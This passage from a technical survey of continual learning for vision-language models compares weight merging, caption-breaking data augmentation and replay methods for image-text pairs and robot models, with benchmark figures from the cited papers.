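where $\theta'_t$ comes from training $\theta_{t-1}$ on the new data and $w$ lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Each update thus moves the model only 5–15% of the way to its fine-tuned weights. Zero-shot ability rose during the first updates and ended slightly above its starting point, though the model learned less than with plain fine-tuning.

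*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024) later compared ways of merging on the same benchmark. Training each model separately from the original CLIP and then merging them all scored 54.6% on a combined measure of learning and retention, while plain training with replay scored 59.1%. Adding replay and giving more weight to recent models raised the merged model's score to 58.9%. The running average did best, both as the starting point for each update and as the model to use afterwards. When it was used in both roles, seven merging techniques, some of them elaborate, learned about equally well. The running average kept its advantage over sequences of 50 and 100 updates, while several alternatives started well and then dropped sharply.

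TiC-CLIP instead treats pretraining itself as the stream. Garg and colleagues sorted up to 12.7 billion image-text pairs by the year they appeared on the web and trained CLIP from scratch on successive years, up to 2022. The table shows final ImageNet accuracy at the second-largest scale and total computation relative to sequential training.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
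| New data only | 44.7 | 1 |
| New data, with weights merged after each step | 45.8 | 1 |
| New data and a limited sample of old data | 47.7 | 1 |
| New data and all old data | 48.9 | 1 |
| The same, trained for longer | 53.0 | 1.5 |
| Retraining from scratch at every step | 53.6 | 4 |

Continuing to train the last model with replay came within a point of full retraining and used well under half the computation. Merging helped much less than replay. At a smaller scale, LwF adapted to distil image-text similarities gave 19.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as sequential training. Replaying all old data gave 24.0%.

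Garg and colleagues also found that lowering the peak learning rate in later steps hurt performance, the opposite of the result on FoMo-in-Flux. This is probably because the model in TiC-CLIP has more left to learn. Each step trains it on a large batch of web data while it is still improving at everything, whereas FoMo-in-Flux makes small additions to a model that has finished pretraining.

Merging can also protect CLIP on narrow streams without any old data. Huang and colleagues included MagMax in their comparison. It fine-tunes CLIP on each task in sequence, then keeps the largest change that any task made to each weight. After CIFAR-100, its average accuracy on food, pets and ImageNet was 78.0%, a point below the original model. On ImageNet-R it finished at 80.9%, less than two points behind MG-CLIP. But on VTAB, where CLIP had the most to learn, it reached 53.9%, against 91.5% for MG-CLIP.

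## Data augmentation that suits one modality and breaks the pair

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its examples, such as a mirrored, cropped or slightly recoloured photograph. It gives an image classifier more training data with little extra effort, because a mirrored car is still a car, and several continual-learning methods for images depend on it. But in an image-text pair, the text may describe what the alteration changes. The text then no longer matches the image, yet the model still trains on the two as a correct pair.

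### What CLOM gets from crops and rotations

*Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking* (Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLOM, a class-incremental image classifier that relies heavily on augmentation. Masks protect the parts of the network that earlier tasks use, which prevents nearly all forgetting. The model must still work out which task a test image belongs to, so CLOM trains each task's classifier to give low scores to images from outside the task, then predicts the class with the highest score across all tasks.

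Augmentation supplies the practice in rejecting outsiders:

1. Make two versions of each training image, using random flips, colour changes and crops.
2. Rotate each version by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and keep all the results, so that a batch of $N$ images becomes $8N$.
3. Treat every rotation as a new class. "Car" and "car turned by 90 degrees" are now as distinct as "car" and "ship".
4. Train the features with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Then freeze the features and train a linear classifier on all the classes, including the rotated ones.
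5. At test time, rotate the image in all four ways and average the four matching scores for each original class.

A car on its side has the same colours and textures as an upright car but counts as a different class, so the model has to learn more than those features. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes split into five tasks) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes split into ten tasks).

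| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, no rotation | CIFAR-10, with rotation | CIFAR-100, no rotation | CIFAR-100, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 49.1 | 72.7 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Colour change only | 50.9 | 70.2 | 28.7 | 41.8 |
| Crop only | 58.4 | 79.4 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| All three | 74.0 | 88.0 | 50.2 | 65.2 |

Cropping plus rotation reached 79.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.0% and 50.2% for the other three augmentations combined. Most of this gain comes from identifying the right task. When the model is given the task, adding rotation to the other three augmentations raises CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 97.6% to 98.7%.

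Augmentation did not prevent the forgetting, though. When Kim and colleagues kept all the augmentations but weakened the masks until they protected almost nothing, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. They also attribute the lower scores of two other image methods to forgetting. These are PASS, which also rotates its images, and Co²L, which applies a contrastive loss to replayed examples.

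Augmentation is also useful in replay. With a memory of 20 images per class, the model trains on the same few images repeatedly, and random crops and flips make each repeat a little different.

Augmentation assumes that the label still fits the image after the change. This can fail even for images alone, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The assumption is usually safe with class names because they describe so little of a picture, but it is less safe with captions, which describe much more.

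### "The red car to the left of the tree"

When an augmentation changes either a photograph or its caption, a contrastive loss still treats the two as a matching pair, even if the caption no longer describes the photograph.

| Change | Result | Still true? | What a contrastive loss then teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | The car is to the right of the tree | No | "Left" and "right" are interchangeable |
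| Mild colour jitter | The car is a darker red | Yes | Lighting does not matter |
| Strong colour jitter | The car is blue | No | "Red" says little about colour |
| Crop that keeps both objects | A closer view | Yes | Framing does not matter |
| Crop that loses the tree | A car alone | No | "Tree" fits pictures without trees |
| Clockwise rotation by 90 degrees | The car is above the tree | No | "To the left of" can mean "above" |
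| Deleting "red" | "The car to the left of the tree" | Yes, but vaguer | Captions can leave out colour |
| Deleting "left" | "The red car to the of the tree" | Unclear | Position words matter little |
| Careful paraphrase | "A tree stands to the right of a red car" | Yes | Different wordings can mean the same |
| Loose paraphrase | "There is a red car by a tree" | Yes, but vaguer | Captions can leave out position |

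Deleting words from the caption "the red car to the left of the tree" tends to make it vague or ungrammatical, while changing the image often makes the caption false. Text edits can also make a caption false. Swapping "car" and "tree" gives "the red tree to the left of the car", and deleting "no" from "a street with no cars" reverses its meaning.

The harm from flips is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a training batch also contains "the red car to the right of the tree" with its own photograph, and only these two captions compete. If augmentation flips each image half the time, each caption appears equally often with each layout. A model that reads the layout correctly and gives the fitting caption a probability of 0.9 is then "wrong" half the time, and its average loss is

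$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.9)+\tfrac12(-\ln 0.1)\approx 1.20$$

A model that cannot distinguish left from right assigns each caption a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$. Training therefore pushes a model that can distinguish them to lose that ability. In a continual stream this would look like forgetting, but replaying old pairs with the same random flips would make it worse. Ordinary classification tests would probably not detect the problem, because class names rarely mention left or right.

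With distillation, the effect depends on which image the old copy of the model receives. If the old and new models both receive the flipped photograph with the original caption, the target is the old model's similarity for that false pair. An old model that can distinguish left from right will give the false pair a lower similarity than the true pair, and the new model will learn to do the same. This is harmless, just as ZSCL could distil on sentences that described none of its images. But if the old model receives the original photograph and the new model receives the flipped one, the target is the high similarity of a true pair, and distillation trains the same error into the new model as the contrastive loss does. A method that uses both losses, such as Mod-X, would need true pairs for its contrastive loss in either case.

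CLOM's rotated classes are even harder to transfer. An image classifier can use any new class number for a car on its side, but a model that learns from captions needs a text for the rotated photograph. The old caption is false, and a new one such as "a sideways photograph of a red car and a tree" is true but mostly teaches the model about camera angles. Treating the rotated image as a mismatch for its old caption would teach the model to reject a picture that does contain a red car and a tree.

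Developers of large image-text models have tended to avoid the problem by augmenting very little. *MixGen* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) notes that CLIP used only random crops, and that ViLT used a broader set of image changes but left out colour inversion.

### Tissue slides and genes

Augmentation can also break pairs that don't include captions. ConSlide, a continual-learning method for microscope slides of tissue, breaks slides into patches and reorganises them for replay. In *ConSurv*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call this strategy incompatible with streams that include other modalities. Their model uses a tissue slide and genomic data to predict how long a cancer patient will survive. If a reorganised slide contained patches from several patients, no single genomic record or survival time would belong to it, so both the pair and the label would break. The objection is plausible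 but untested, because ConSlide is not among the methods they compare.

ConSurv keeps each patient's data together. It stores features from a small number of patients and penalises changes in the slide features, the genomic features and the combined representation. It also adds modules that route each cancer type through its own mix of shared subnetworks. The main score is the concordance index, which measures how well the model ranks patients by survival time and is 0.5 for random guessing. After training on four cancer datasets, ConSurv averaged 0.601, compared with 0.572 for sequential fine-tuning, 0.591 for LwF and 0.611 for joint training. Its lead over LwF is much smaller than the standard deviation across the five data splits (0.045), so it is little evidence of whether keeping pairs intact helps. Plain replay does not rearrange slides either, but it scored 0.561, below fine-tuning.

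### Editing the caption to match

The most direct fix is to check the caption before changing the image. *Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent et al., 2023) does this for phrase grounding, in which a model draws a box around each object that a caption names. The method skips colour jitter whenever the caption contains a colour word. This keeps those captions true, but about 49% of the training captions contain one, so nearly half the pairs get no jitter. A word list also misses captions that only imply a colour, such as "a ripe tomato".

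They tried two rules for flips. One leaves the image unflipped if its caption contains "left" or "right". The other flips the image and edits the caption, so "the red car to the left of the tree" becomes "the red car to the right of the tree". It uses a list of position words and variants such as "leftmost", because swapping "left" and "right" wherever they occur would wrongly change captions such as "the car that left the road".

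The table shows the average precision of the boxes when the model trains with one augmentation at a time. Referring expressions are phrases that single out one object, such as "the man on the left". GQA is a set of questions about images.

| Augmentation | Flickr30K | Referring expressions | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 |
| Colour jitter, unless the caption names a colour | 32.4 | 29.6 | 20.2 |
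| Flip, unless the caption has "left" or "right" | 34.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Flip, with edited caption | 34.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| Masking random pixels | 34.5 | 29.8 | 20.6 |
| Masking a block of the image | 33.8 | 29.7 | 21.1 |

Masking pixels ignores the caption, yet it helped at least as much as the careful colour jitter on all three datasets, so gains of two or three points may come from varied images alone. The gain most likely to come from handling the pair properly is on referring expressions, where editing captions beat skipping them by 5.7 points. Each edited pair is a new, correct example of what "right" means, which these expressions test. Editing gave no advantage on GQA.

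Even the 5.7 points need some caution. The word list came mainly from the referring-expression data. The method's description also implies that the two models trained on different flipped images, because the editing rule flips only images whose captions contain a listed position word and the skipping rule flips only the others. Yi and colleagues did not test an ordinary flip that leaves the false captions in place, which would measure how much harm a broken pair does. With larger input images, their full set of augmentations added 3.3 points on referring expressions and one point or less on the other two datasets.

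### Blending two pairs

MixGen changes both the image and the caption without needing a word list. It averages the pixels of two images and joins their captions. If the second image shows a dog on a beach, the blended image gets the caption "the red car to the left of the tree a dog on a beach". Both halves of the caption are still roughly true, although the car's red will have faded. MixGen replaces a quarter of each training batch with these blends.

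Hao and colleagues also tried changing only one side of the pair, which comes close to testing whether the pair has to stay consistent. They measured retrieval as the sum of six recall scores, with a maximum of 600.

| Training pairs | COCO | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 470.7 | 555.7 |
| Blended image, both captions (MixGen) | 477.7 | 561.0 |
| Blended image, one caption | 470.0 | 557.2 |
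| One image, both captions | 472.3 | 555.4 |
| Blended image, random half of the joined words | 477.1 | 559.2 |
| Image blended in random proportions, both captions | 467.4 | 553.2 |

Changing both the image and the caption worked better than changing only one. The gain on COCO is 7.0 points summed over the recall scores, or about 1.2 points each. Dropping half of the words at random barely hurt the results, which fits the car example, where deletion mostly made the caption vaguer. Blending images in random proportions did hurt, since one picture usually dominates the blend and half of the caption then describes something barely visible.

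But consistency cannot be the whole explanation. Another variant blended the images in random proportions and kept words from each caption in the same proportions. This should have restored the match, but it scored 463.7 on COCO, the worst result of all. MixGen's benefit also varied widely between models, from 3.2 for TCL and 4.1 for CLIP to 17.2 for ViLT, which scored only 172.5 without it.

### Learning what to change

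Editing words and blending pixels both require knowing what the modalities are. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Multimodal Data Augmentation in Feature Space*, wanted a method that would also work for tables of numbers and categories. They use a photograph of a plane trailing a loop of smoke to illustrate the danger of augmenting each modality separately. One standard image augmentation cropped out the loop, but the image was still labelled as entailing a sentence about the plane doing a loop. Others removed the plane, or recoloured the smoke so that the plane looked as if it might be on fire.

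Their method, LeMDA, changes features instead of raw inputs. Each modality's encoder first produces its features. A second network then alters the features of all modalities together, and the main model trains on both the original and altered versions. If $\hat y$ is the main model's prediction from the original features and $\hat y_G$ its prediction from the altered ones, the two networks minimise

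$$\text{main model: } L(\hat y)+L(\hat y_G)\qquad\text{augmentation network: } -L(\hat y_G)+L_{\text{consist}}(\hat y,\hat y_G)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary task loss. The augmentation network thus looks for changes that make an example harder, while the consistency term penalises changes that alter the prediction. The term applies only when the main model gives its top answer a probability above 0.5, since an unsure prediction is a poor guide to the true label.

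On Hateful Memes, where the harm often lies in the combination of picture and text, accuracy was 69.4% with no augmentation, 70.6% with separate augmentation of each modality, 75.1% with MixGen and 75.6% with LeMDA. LeMDA reached 74.3% without its consistency term, which preserves the label, so that term accounts for about 1.3 points of LeMDA's 6.2-point gain. Most of the rest comes from training on harder examples.

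Separate augmentation did surprisingly little harm. It beat no augmentation on seven of the eight datasets, though often by a small margin. On SNLI-VE, the source of the plane photograph, it scored 79.3%, against 79.2% without augmentation. These results suggest that a moderate share of false pairs does not ruin training, at least when the test requires a broad judgement and seldom depends on a single word such as "left".

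LeMDA's consistency check would be a weak point in a continual stream because it compares the altered example with the current model's prediction. If the model has forgotten an old task, that prediction may be wrong with high confidence.

*RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) gives augmentation a more limited role. It separates what each modality shares with another from what is specific to it. The loss term for the specific part uses augmented views of a single modality, and a separate term covers what the modalities share. The method works on embeddings from pretrained encoders.

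### A direct test with VizWiz captions

All of these repairs come from training on fixed datasets, so their results don't measure forgetting. There is little direct evidence from continual learning, but some comes from *Towards Adaptable and Interactive Image Captioning with Data Augmentation and Episodic Memory*, in which Anagnostopoulou, Hartmann and Sonntag (2023) trained a captioning model on COCO and then on VizWiz, a collection of photographs by visually impaired people. They split VizWiz into five parts according to the objects mentioned in the captions, and trained on them in sequence with a little replay. They made each part ten times larger by altering the images, paraphrasing the captions or doing both.

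The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a generated caption matches the wording of human-written captions, with more weight on distinctive phrases.

| CIDEr | No augmentation | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part, right after training on it | 18.8 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| First part, after all five | 11.8 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| All parts, after all five | 21.2 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 12.1 |

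Every kind of augmentation lowered the model's scores, and augmenting only the images lowered them drastically. Little of this drop came from forgetting earlier parts of the stream. With image-only augmentation, the model was already 12 points behind after the first part, and it scored only 3.7 on the fifth part right after training on it, compared with 25.9 without augmentation. It may also have forgotten somewhat faster. Its score on the first part fell by 56% over the sequence, compared with 37% without augmentation, though a percentage drop from such a low score is not very reliable.

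The results do not strongly support false captions as the cause of the low score. Augmenting both images and captions used the same image alterations but gave a final score of 12.1, far above the 3.3 from augmenting images alone. A paraphrase of a false caption is normally still false, so something else must explain the difference. The model may have memorised captions. When only the images changed, it was trained on the same wording with ten distorted versions of each photograph. Its own captions later used 2,418 different words, compared with 1,383 without augmentation, but matched the human captions far less well.

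The image alterations were also harsh, combining contrast changes, two kinds of distortion, blur, flips and rotation. Many VizWiz captions name a brand or product, and blurred or mirrored lettering is hard to read. The caption is then still true of the object photographed, but the image no longer provides the evidence for it. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues did not test each alteration separately or try flipping the images and correcting the captions to match.

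Paraphrasing failed because one of the two tools tended to shorten captions. For example, it turned a remark that some foreign currency on a table looked "kind of exotic" into "The table has foreign currency on it." The model learned to write shorter captions too, averaging 7.9 words instead of 10.2, and CIDEr penalises the missing detail. Nearly all the remaining meaning was correct, so the problem was mostly lost information rather than a mismatch with the image.

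The captioner was already old in 2023, since it was based on Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that generates captions with a recurrent network. A large pretrained model might handle distorted images better, or it might be harmed more by false captions. The experiment gives a good reason to be careful with image augmentation in captioning streams, but it does not measure how much harm a broken pair does.

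### One text as speech and as a printed image

One way to avoid mismatched pairs is to generate the other modalities from the text. *Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) converts a written question to speech and also prints its words as an image. It then trains a multimodal language model to give the same answer to all three versions, keeping the encoders frozen and updating the language model with LoRA. The versions match because they come from the same text, apart from errors in recognizing the printed or spoken words.

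Their adaptive version gives more weight to whichever form the model finds hardest. For losses $L_m$ on text, speech and image, it minimises

$$\tau\log\left(\frac13\sum_m e^{L_m/\tau}\right)$$

If the losses are 1, 1 and 2 and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the hardest form gets 58% of the weight in the update and the other two get 21% each. A very high temperature gives the plain average.

The tests covered questions about fictional authors and edits to known facts, such as changing the answer to a question from "Mars" to "Moon". All the scores below are for text questions.

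| Training | Recall on reworded questions (%) | Edited answer to reworded questions (%) | Unrelated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.3 | 61.8 | 17.5 |
| Text, speech and printed image | 57.5 | 87.0 | 18.1 |
| Text and a paraphrase | 54.6 | 86.7 | 17.4 |
| All of these | 73.9 | 96.3 | 14.2 |

Speech and printed images helped about as much as a single paraphrase, and combining them worked best. More important for multimodal models, text-only updates carried over poorly to speech and images. Across four training methods that changed only the text side, the model gave the edited answer to 96.0% of the original questions in writing, but to only 37.5% in speech and 7.4% as printed images. When training also included speech and printed images, it exceeded 99% in all three forms. A model that learns a new fact from text may therefore still give the old answer when the same question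 is spoken or shown as an image.

This kind of augmentation does not help with the red car example. An image of the printed words "the red car to the left of the tree" contains no car, so training on it teaches a model to read, not what "left" looks like. The results also come from a single round of training rather than a sequence of tasks. The closest thing to a forgetting score is accuracy on unrelated facts. Averaged over the four text-side methods, it fell slightly, from 17.5% to 15.9%, when Kulshreshtha and colleagues added speech and images.

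## Replay when each memory is a pair

Replay in CLiMB stored complete examples, and it protected earlier tasks well until the appearance of the input changed. A complete example is an image, a question and an answer for a model that answers questions about photographs, or an image and its caption for CLIP. Storing the parts together keeps them correctly matched, but images take up nearly all the memory, and a sample that represents the images well may represent the questions badly.

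### What 10,000 pairs take up

An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three one-byte colour values per pixel and takes up $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ bytes. A short question and its answer come to about 50 characters, or 50 bytes, so 10,000 of them need 0.5 MB. The images need far more, however one stores them:

| How each image is stored | Bytes per image | 10,000 images |
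|---|---|---|
| JPEG, 224 by 224 (assuming 20 KB each) | 20,000 | 200 MB |
| Uncompressed, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 1.5 GB |
| Features of 36 image regions, each 2,048 four-byte numbers | 294,912 | 2.9 GB |
| Uncompressed, 640 by 480 | 921,600 | 9.2 GB |

Even when the images are stored as JPEGs, the text takes up only a quarter of one per cent of the memory, so almost all the possible savings would come from dropping images. Keeping several questions about each stored image also takes little extra space. The space for one more JPEG would hold 400 more questions, though 400 questions about one bus would teach a model little about other vehicles.

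The region features in the third row come from an object detector, and some question-answering models use them instead of pixels. They take up more space than the small image. Stored features also go out of date unless their encoder is kept frozen.

### Balanced over objects, unbalanced over questions

An image classifier's memory usually holds the same number of examples per class, but a memory of pairs has to balance several things at once. *No Images, No Problem* (Marouf, Tartaglione and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of VQAv2 with ten question types and 80 object classes. The training data contain 160,179 yes/no questions ("Are the windows big?") but only 5,868 questions about causes ("Why is the dog jumping?").

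Suppose a memory of 5,000 examples is split evenly among the 80 object classes, or about 62 per class. If every class has the same mix of question types as the whole dataset, those 62 include about 19 judgement questions and, on average, less than one causal question. Many classes would have no causal questions. Balancing over all 800 combinations of object and question type would leave about six examples for each, and adding a third attribute, such as the kind of scene, would leave even fewer.

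Choosing examples by clustering is also less reliable. Lei, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Replay*, tested it on two sequences of six question-answering tasks, one in which the scenes change (such as shops, workplaces and homes) and one in which the required skill changes (such as recognising objects, comparing them or reading text). They grouped examples by the model's combined image-question features and stored those nearest the centre of each group. Compared with storing a random sample, this raised final accuracy by 0.7 points when the scenes changed but lowered it by 2.4 points when the skills changed. They suspect that the combined features do not separate kinds of reasoning clearly enough for clustering to work.

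*RIFAR* (2026), a later paper on robots, describes PHASER, a method that divides the memory among the phases of a manipulation task. PHASER picks examples partly by how similar each image is to its paired instruction.

### Storing less than a full pair

Several methods replace part of the stored pair with something that takes less storage or is less sensitive. Lei and colleagues replace the image with text that describes the scene. In QUAD, Marouf and colleagues keep old questions and ask them about new images. IncCLIP (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2022, *Generative Negative Text Replay for Continual Vision-Language Pretraining*) still stores real pairs but adds generated texts as wrong answers. The table compares each method with ordinary replay.

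| Stream | Memory for ordinary replay | Fine-tuning | Ordinary replay | New method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Replay, changing scenes | Same size as the text generator and its prompts | 26.92 | 36.50 | 33.05 | 48.45 |
| Symbolic Replay, changing skills | The same | 26.16 | 41.84 | 42.01 | 57.53 |
| QUAD, VQAv2 | 5,000 examples | 14.92 | 36.99 | 39.25 | 51.64 |
| QUAD, questions about videos | 500 examples | 12.68 | 30.55 | 31.70 | 35.92 |
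| IncCLIP, zero-shot classification | 10% of the pairs | – | 16.29 | 21.57 | 32.61 |

The scores are final accuracies in per cent, except for the video questions, where the score measures how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one.

### Scene graphs instead of images

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "cup on table". Symbolic Replay trains a small language model, DistilGPT2, to write scene graphs together with questions and answers. It works as follows:

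1. After each task, save short prompts of one to three scene-graph items, sampled according to how often they occurred in that task.
2. Before the next task, give the prompts to the generator, which completes each scene graph and writes a question and an answer.
3. Train the generator on the new task's scene graphs, questions and answers, mixed with what it has just written.
4. Train the question-answering model on the new examples and the generated ones. A separate model turns each new image into a scene graph too, so the question-answering model gets used to reading scenes as text.

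The method keeps no real images, questions or answers from the old tasks, so anything a scene graph leaves out, such as the exact look of an object, is lost. This explains why, in the table, the method trails ordinary replay when the scenes change but matches it when the skills change. An ablation shows the same pattern. With generated questions and answers alone, accuracy was 29.5% on changing scenes and 40.2% on changing skills. Adding scene graphs raised these figures to 32.1% and 44.2%. On changing skills, most of the gain over fine-tuning comes from the questions and answers.

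Lei and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, keeping old images with their answers and generating the questions. It reached 29.2% and 31.4%, less than Symbolic Replay achieved without any real images.

Lei and colleagues report that 612 KB of prompts work about as well as 24 MB of real examples on changing scenes and 60 MB on changing skills. These figures leave out the generator, whose 82 million weights take up about 330 MB at four bytes each. With the generator included, real examples take less space for about the same accuracy on a sequence this short. The generator does not grow with the number of tasks, so the method could take less space than real examples on a much longer sequence. It also suits cases where privacy rules forbid storing images, although training the generator requires annotated scene graphs.

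### Old questions about new images

QUAD stores questions without their images or answers. If the current task is to count cars, it might take "What colour is the car?" from memory and ask it about a new photograph. The previous copy of the model answers with probabilities, and the current model learns to give the same ones:

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_a p_{\text{old}}(a\mid x,q)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(a\mid x,q)$$

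Here $x$ is a new image, $q$ is a stored question, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the previous and current models assign to answer $a$. QUAD prioritizes questions about objects from the current task, because a question about the number of cows is less useful when the image shows cars.

QUAD is close to LwF, but it gives the old model questions from earlier tasks rather than questions from the new task, which the old model may be unable to answer. This keeps the current model from answering a question about colour with a number.

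A second loss, attention distillation, trains the current model to copy the previous model's attention, both within each modality and between words and image regions. Without it, QUAD scored 30.7% on VQAv2, more than six points below ordinary replay. Adding it raised the score to 39.3%. Attention distillation alone gave 13.3%, below sequential fine-tuning. These results show that replaying questions with attention distillation can beat replaying full examples without it. They do not show that old images are unnecessary, because Marouf and colleagues do not report ordinary replay with attention distillation added.

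The two methods also stored the same number of memories but very different amounts of data. At 40 bytes each, 5,000 questions take up 0.2 MB, while 5,000 JPEGs of the size assumed above take up 100 MB. Because questions are so small, QUAD could store many more of them.

QUAD loses the visual detail of old tasks. It had trouble retaining the ability to answer questions that depend heavily on appearance, such as "What type of animal is shown?", and Marouf and colleagues suggest storing some representative images for such tasks. It also outperformed ordinary replay by less on videos. Each model learns from its predecessor's answers, so errors can build up, as they probably did in the similar method of Nikandrou and colleagues. In this experiment, QUAD still outperformed replay through ten question types.

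### Generated texts that are meant to be wrong

If a model trains on an image paired with a generated caption that does not fit it, the model learns a false match. IncCLIP avoids this by using generated texts only as negatives, which are captions the model learns not to match to an image. With CLIP's contrastive loss, a model learns most from negatives that are hard to distinguish from the correct caption.

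To make one, IncCLIP takes two stored captions and blends the vectors that represent their words. It then adjusts the blend until its similarity to the stored images falls within a set range. For generated text $k$ and its similarity $s_{ik}$ to image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, it minimises

$$L_G=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\max(0,\,s_{\min}-s_{ik})+\max(0,\,s_{ik}-s_{\max})\Big]$$

A text below $s_{\min}$ would be too easy to reject, and one above $s_{\max}$ might fit the image. The resulting vectors need not correspond to real sentences. IncCLIP adds 256 of them to each batch and also distils the previous model's image-text similarities.

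Yan and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on two million web pairs, divided into four parts by the kind of object shown. Their method, IncCLIP, beat ordinary replay by an average of 5.3 points over eight classification datasets, but only part of this gain came from the generated texts. On ImageNet, ordinary replay reached 14.5% accuracy. Limiting the growth of the weights raised this to 16.0%, adding distillation to 17.7%, and adding the generated texts to 18.9%.

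When Yan and colleagues let IncCLIP store 20% of the real pairs instead of 10%, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 23.6%, a larger gain than all three additions produced together. With half the pairs in memory, accuracy reached 28.3%, close to the 30.0% from joint training.

### Images drawn from class names

*Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents GIFT, a method that keeps only text and generates the images. Before each task, the image generator Stable Diffusion makes 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The class names in the prompts come from earlier tasks and from ImageNet, which stands in for CLIP's unavailable pretraining data. The current model then learns to reproduce the previous model's similarities between all the images and prompts in a batch. A weaker loss pulls each image towards its own prompt,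 which corrects some of the previous model's mistakes.

On the eleven-task MTIL benchmark, GIFT's final accuracy was 86.0%, 2.4 points above ZSCL and 5.9 points above iCaRL, which replays stored examples. Its accuracy on tasks before training on them was 69.3%, 1.2 points above ZSCL and 18.9 points above iCaRL.

A fairer test of the generated images keeps the distillation and changes only its data. With 1,000 images per task, final accuracy was 84.0% for real ImageNet images and 85.0% for generated ones. With 3,000, it was 84.7% and 84.9%. Generated images did slightly worse than real ones when they showed only ImageNet classes, so the generated set's advantage comes from its choice of subjects. Wu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include 1,000 stored images from the earlier tasks, which would be the natural version of ordinary replay with this number of images.

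The class names fit into a few dozen kilobytes, but the generator has about a billion weights and needs roughly 2 GB at two bytes each. The same space would hold 100,000 small JPEGs, the number ZSCL uses. GIFT also loses whatever a class name does not describe. This may be why generated pictures did harm in He and colleagues' test on CIFAR100, whose images are small and blurry. MTIL's tasks are more varied and mostly use larger photographs.

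The generated pairs can also replace the missing pretraining data in EWC's estimate of which weights matter. Wu and colleagues updated this estimate throughout training. This raised accuracy on tasks not yet learned to 69.3%, from 68.0% with a fixed estimate from 256 pairs, and left final accuracy about the same.

### Plain replay on pretrained robot models

Ordinary replay may need none of these additions when the model has had strong pretraining. The clearest tests use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each memory in these tests combines images, an instruction and the demonstrated action.

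In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026), Liu, Kim and colleagues trained two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on four LIBERO sequences of ten simulated tasks each. Half of every batch came from memory. They compared these models, which have about three billion parameters, with robot models of 15 to 26 million parameters trained mostly from scratch.

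The table gives forgetting in percentage points, averaged over three of the sequences. Forgetting is how far success on a task falls from its level right after training on that task, averaged over all later stages.

| Frames stored per task | Pi0 | GR00T | Small transformer | Small diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about 0.2% of the data) | 58.3 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
| 100 (about 2%) | 11.7 | 18.4 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
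| 1,000 (about 20%) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 10.2 |

Liu, Kim and colleagues write that replay often achieves zero forgetting even with 2% of the data, but the average forgetting they report at that size is low for such a small memory, not zero. On LIBERO-10, the most varied sequence, GR00T lost 52.5 points with 100 frames per task. With 1,000 frames per task, GR00T lost 5.9 points and Pi0 gained 6.8.

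Without replay, pretraining did not make the models resistant to forgetting. Under sequential fine-tuning, Pi0 lost 70 points on one sequence and 56 on another, and EWC reduced these losses only to 61 and 54. GR00T lost about 75 points on both sequences. Its vision encoder and language model were frozen, so the forgetting must have come from the part that produces actions.

A version of Pi0 trained from scratch helps separate the effects of pretraining and model size. With 1,000 frames per task, it forgot as little as the pretrained version but learned less well, with an average success rate of 65.5% compared with 86.3%. Much smaller versions without pretraining forgot more. With a large memory, low forgetting seems to depend partly on model size, while pretraining mainly improves learning. Pretraining reduced forgetting most when the memory was small.

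Some of the lost skill was also easy to recover. After Pi0 had moved on to another task, Liu, Kim and colleagues kept its updated vision-language part and retrained the model on the previous task. Pi0 regained its best success rate in 6–11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer needed 33–187%.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested plain replay on real robot arms. They used a related model, π0.5, on five one-arm and five two-arm tasks, such as hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. They scored tasks from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by 81.0 points in the one-arm sequence and 68.6 in the two-arm sequence. With replay, they rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

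By the fifth one-arm task, the memory held only 25 of the 500 demonstrations for each earlier task. With two demonstrations per task, scores still rose by 0.25 points, but with one they fell by about 9 points. Scores also fell by 21.1 points when only 5% of training steps used stored data. Using stored data in half the steps gave the best retention but made new tasks harder to learn.

Replay even beat joint training with the same number of steps, 97.2 to 82.6 on the one-arm tasks. Much of that gap comes from one task, pressing a button, where replay scored 100 and joint training 33.3. Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed, so the result is weak evidence that learning in sequence is generally better.

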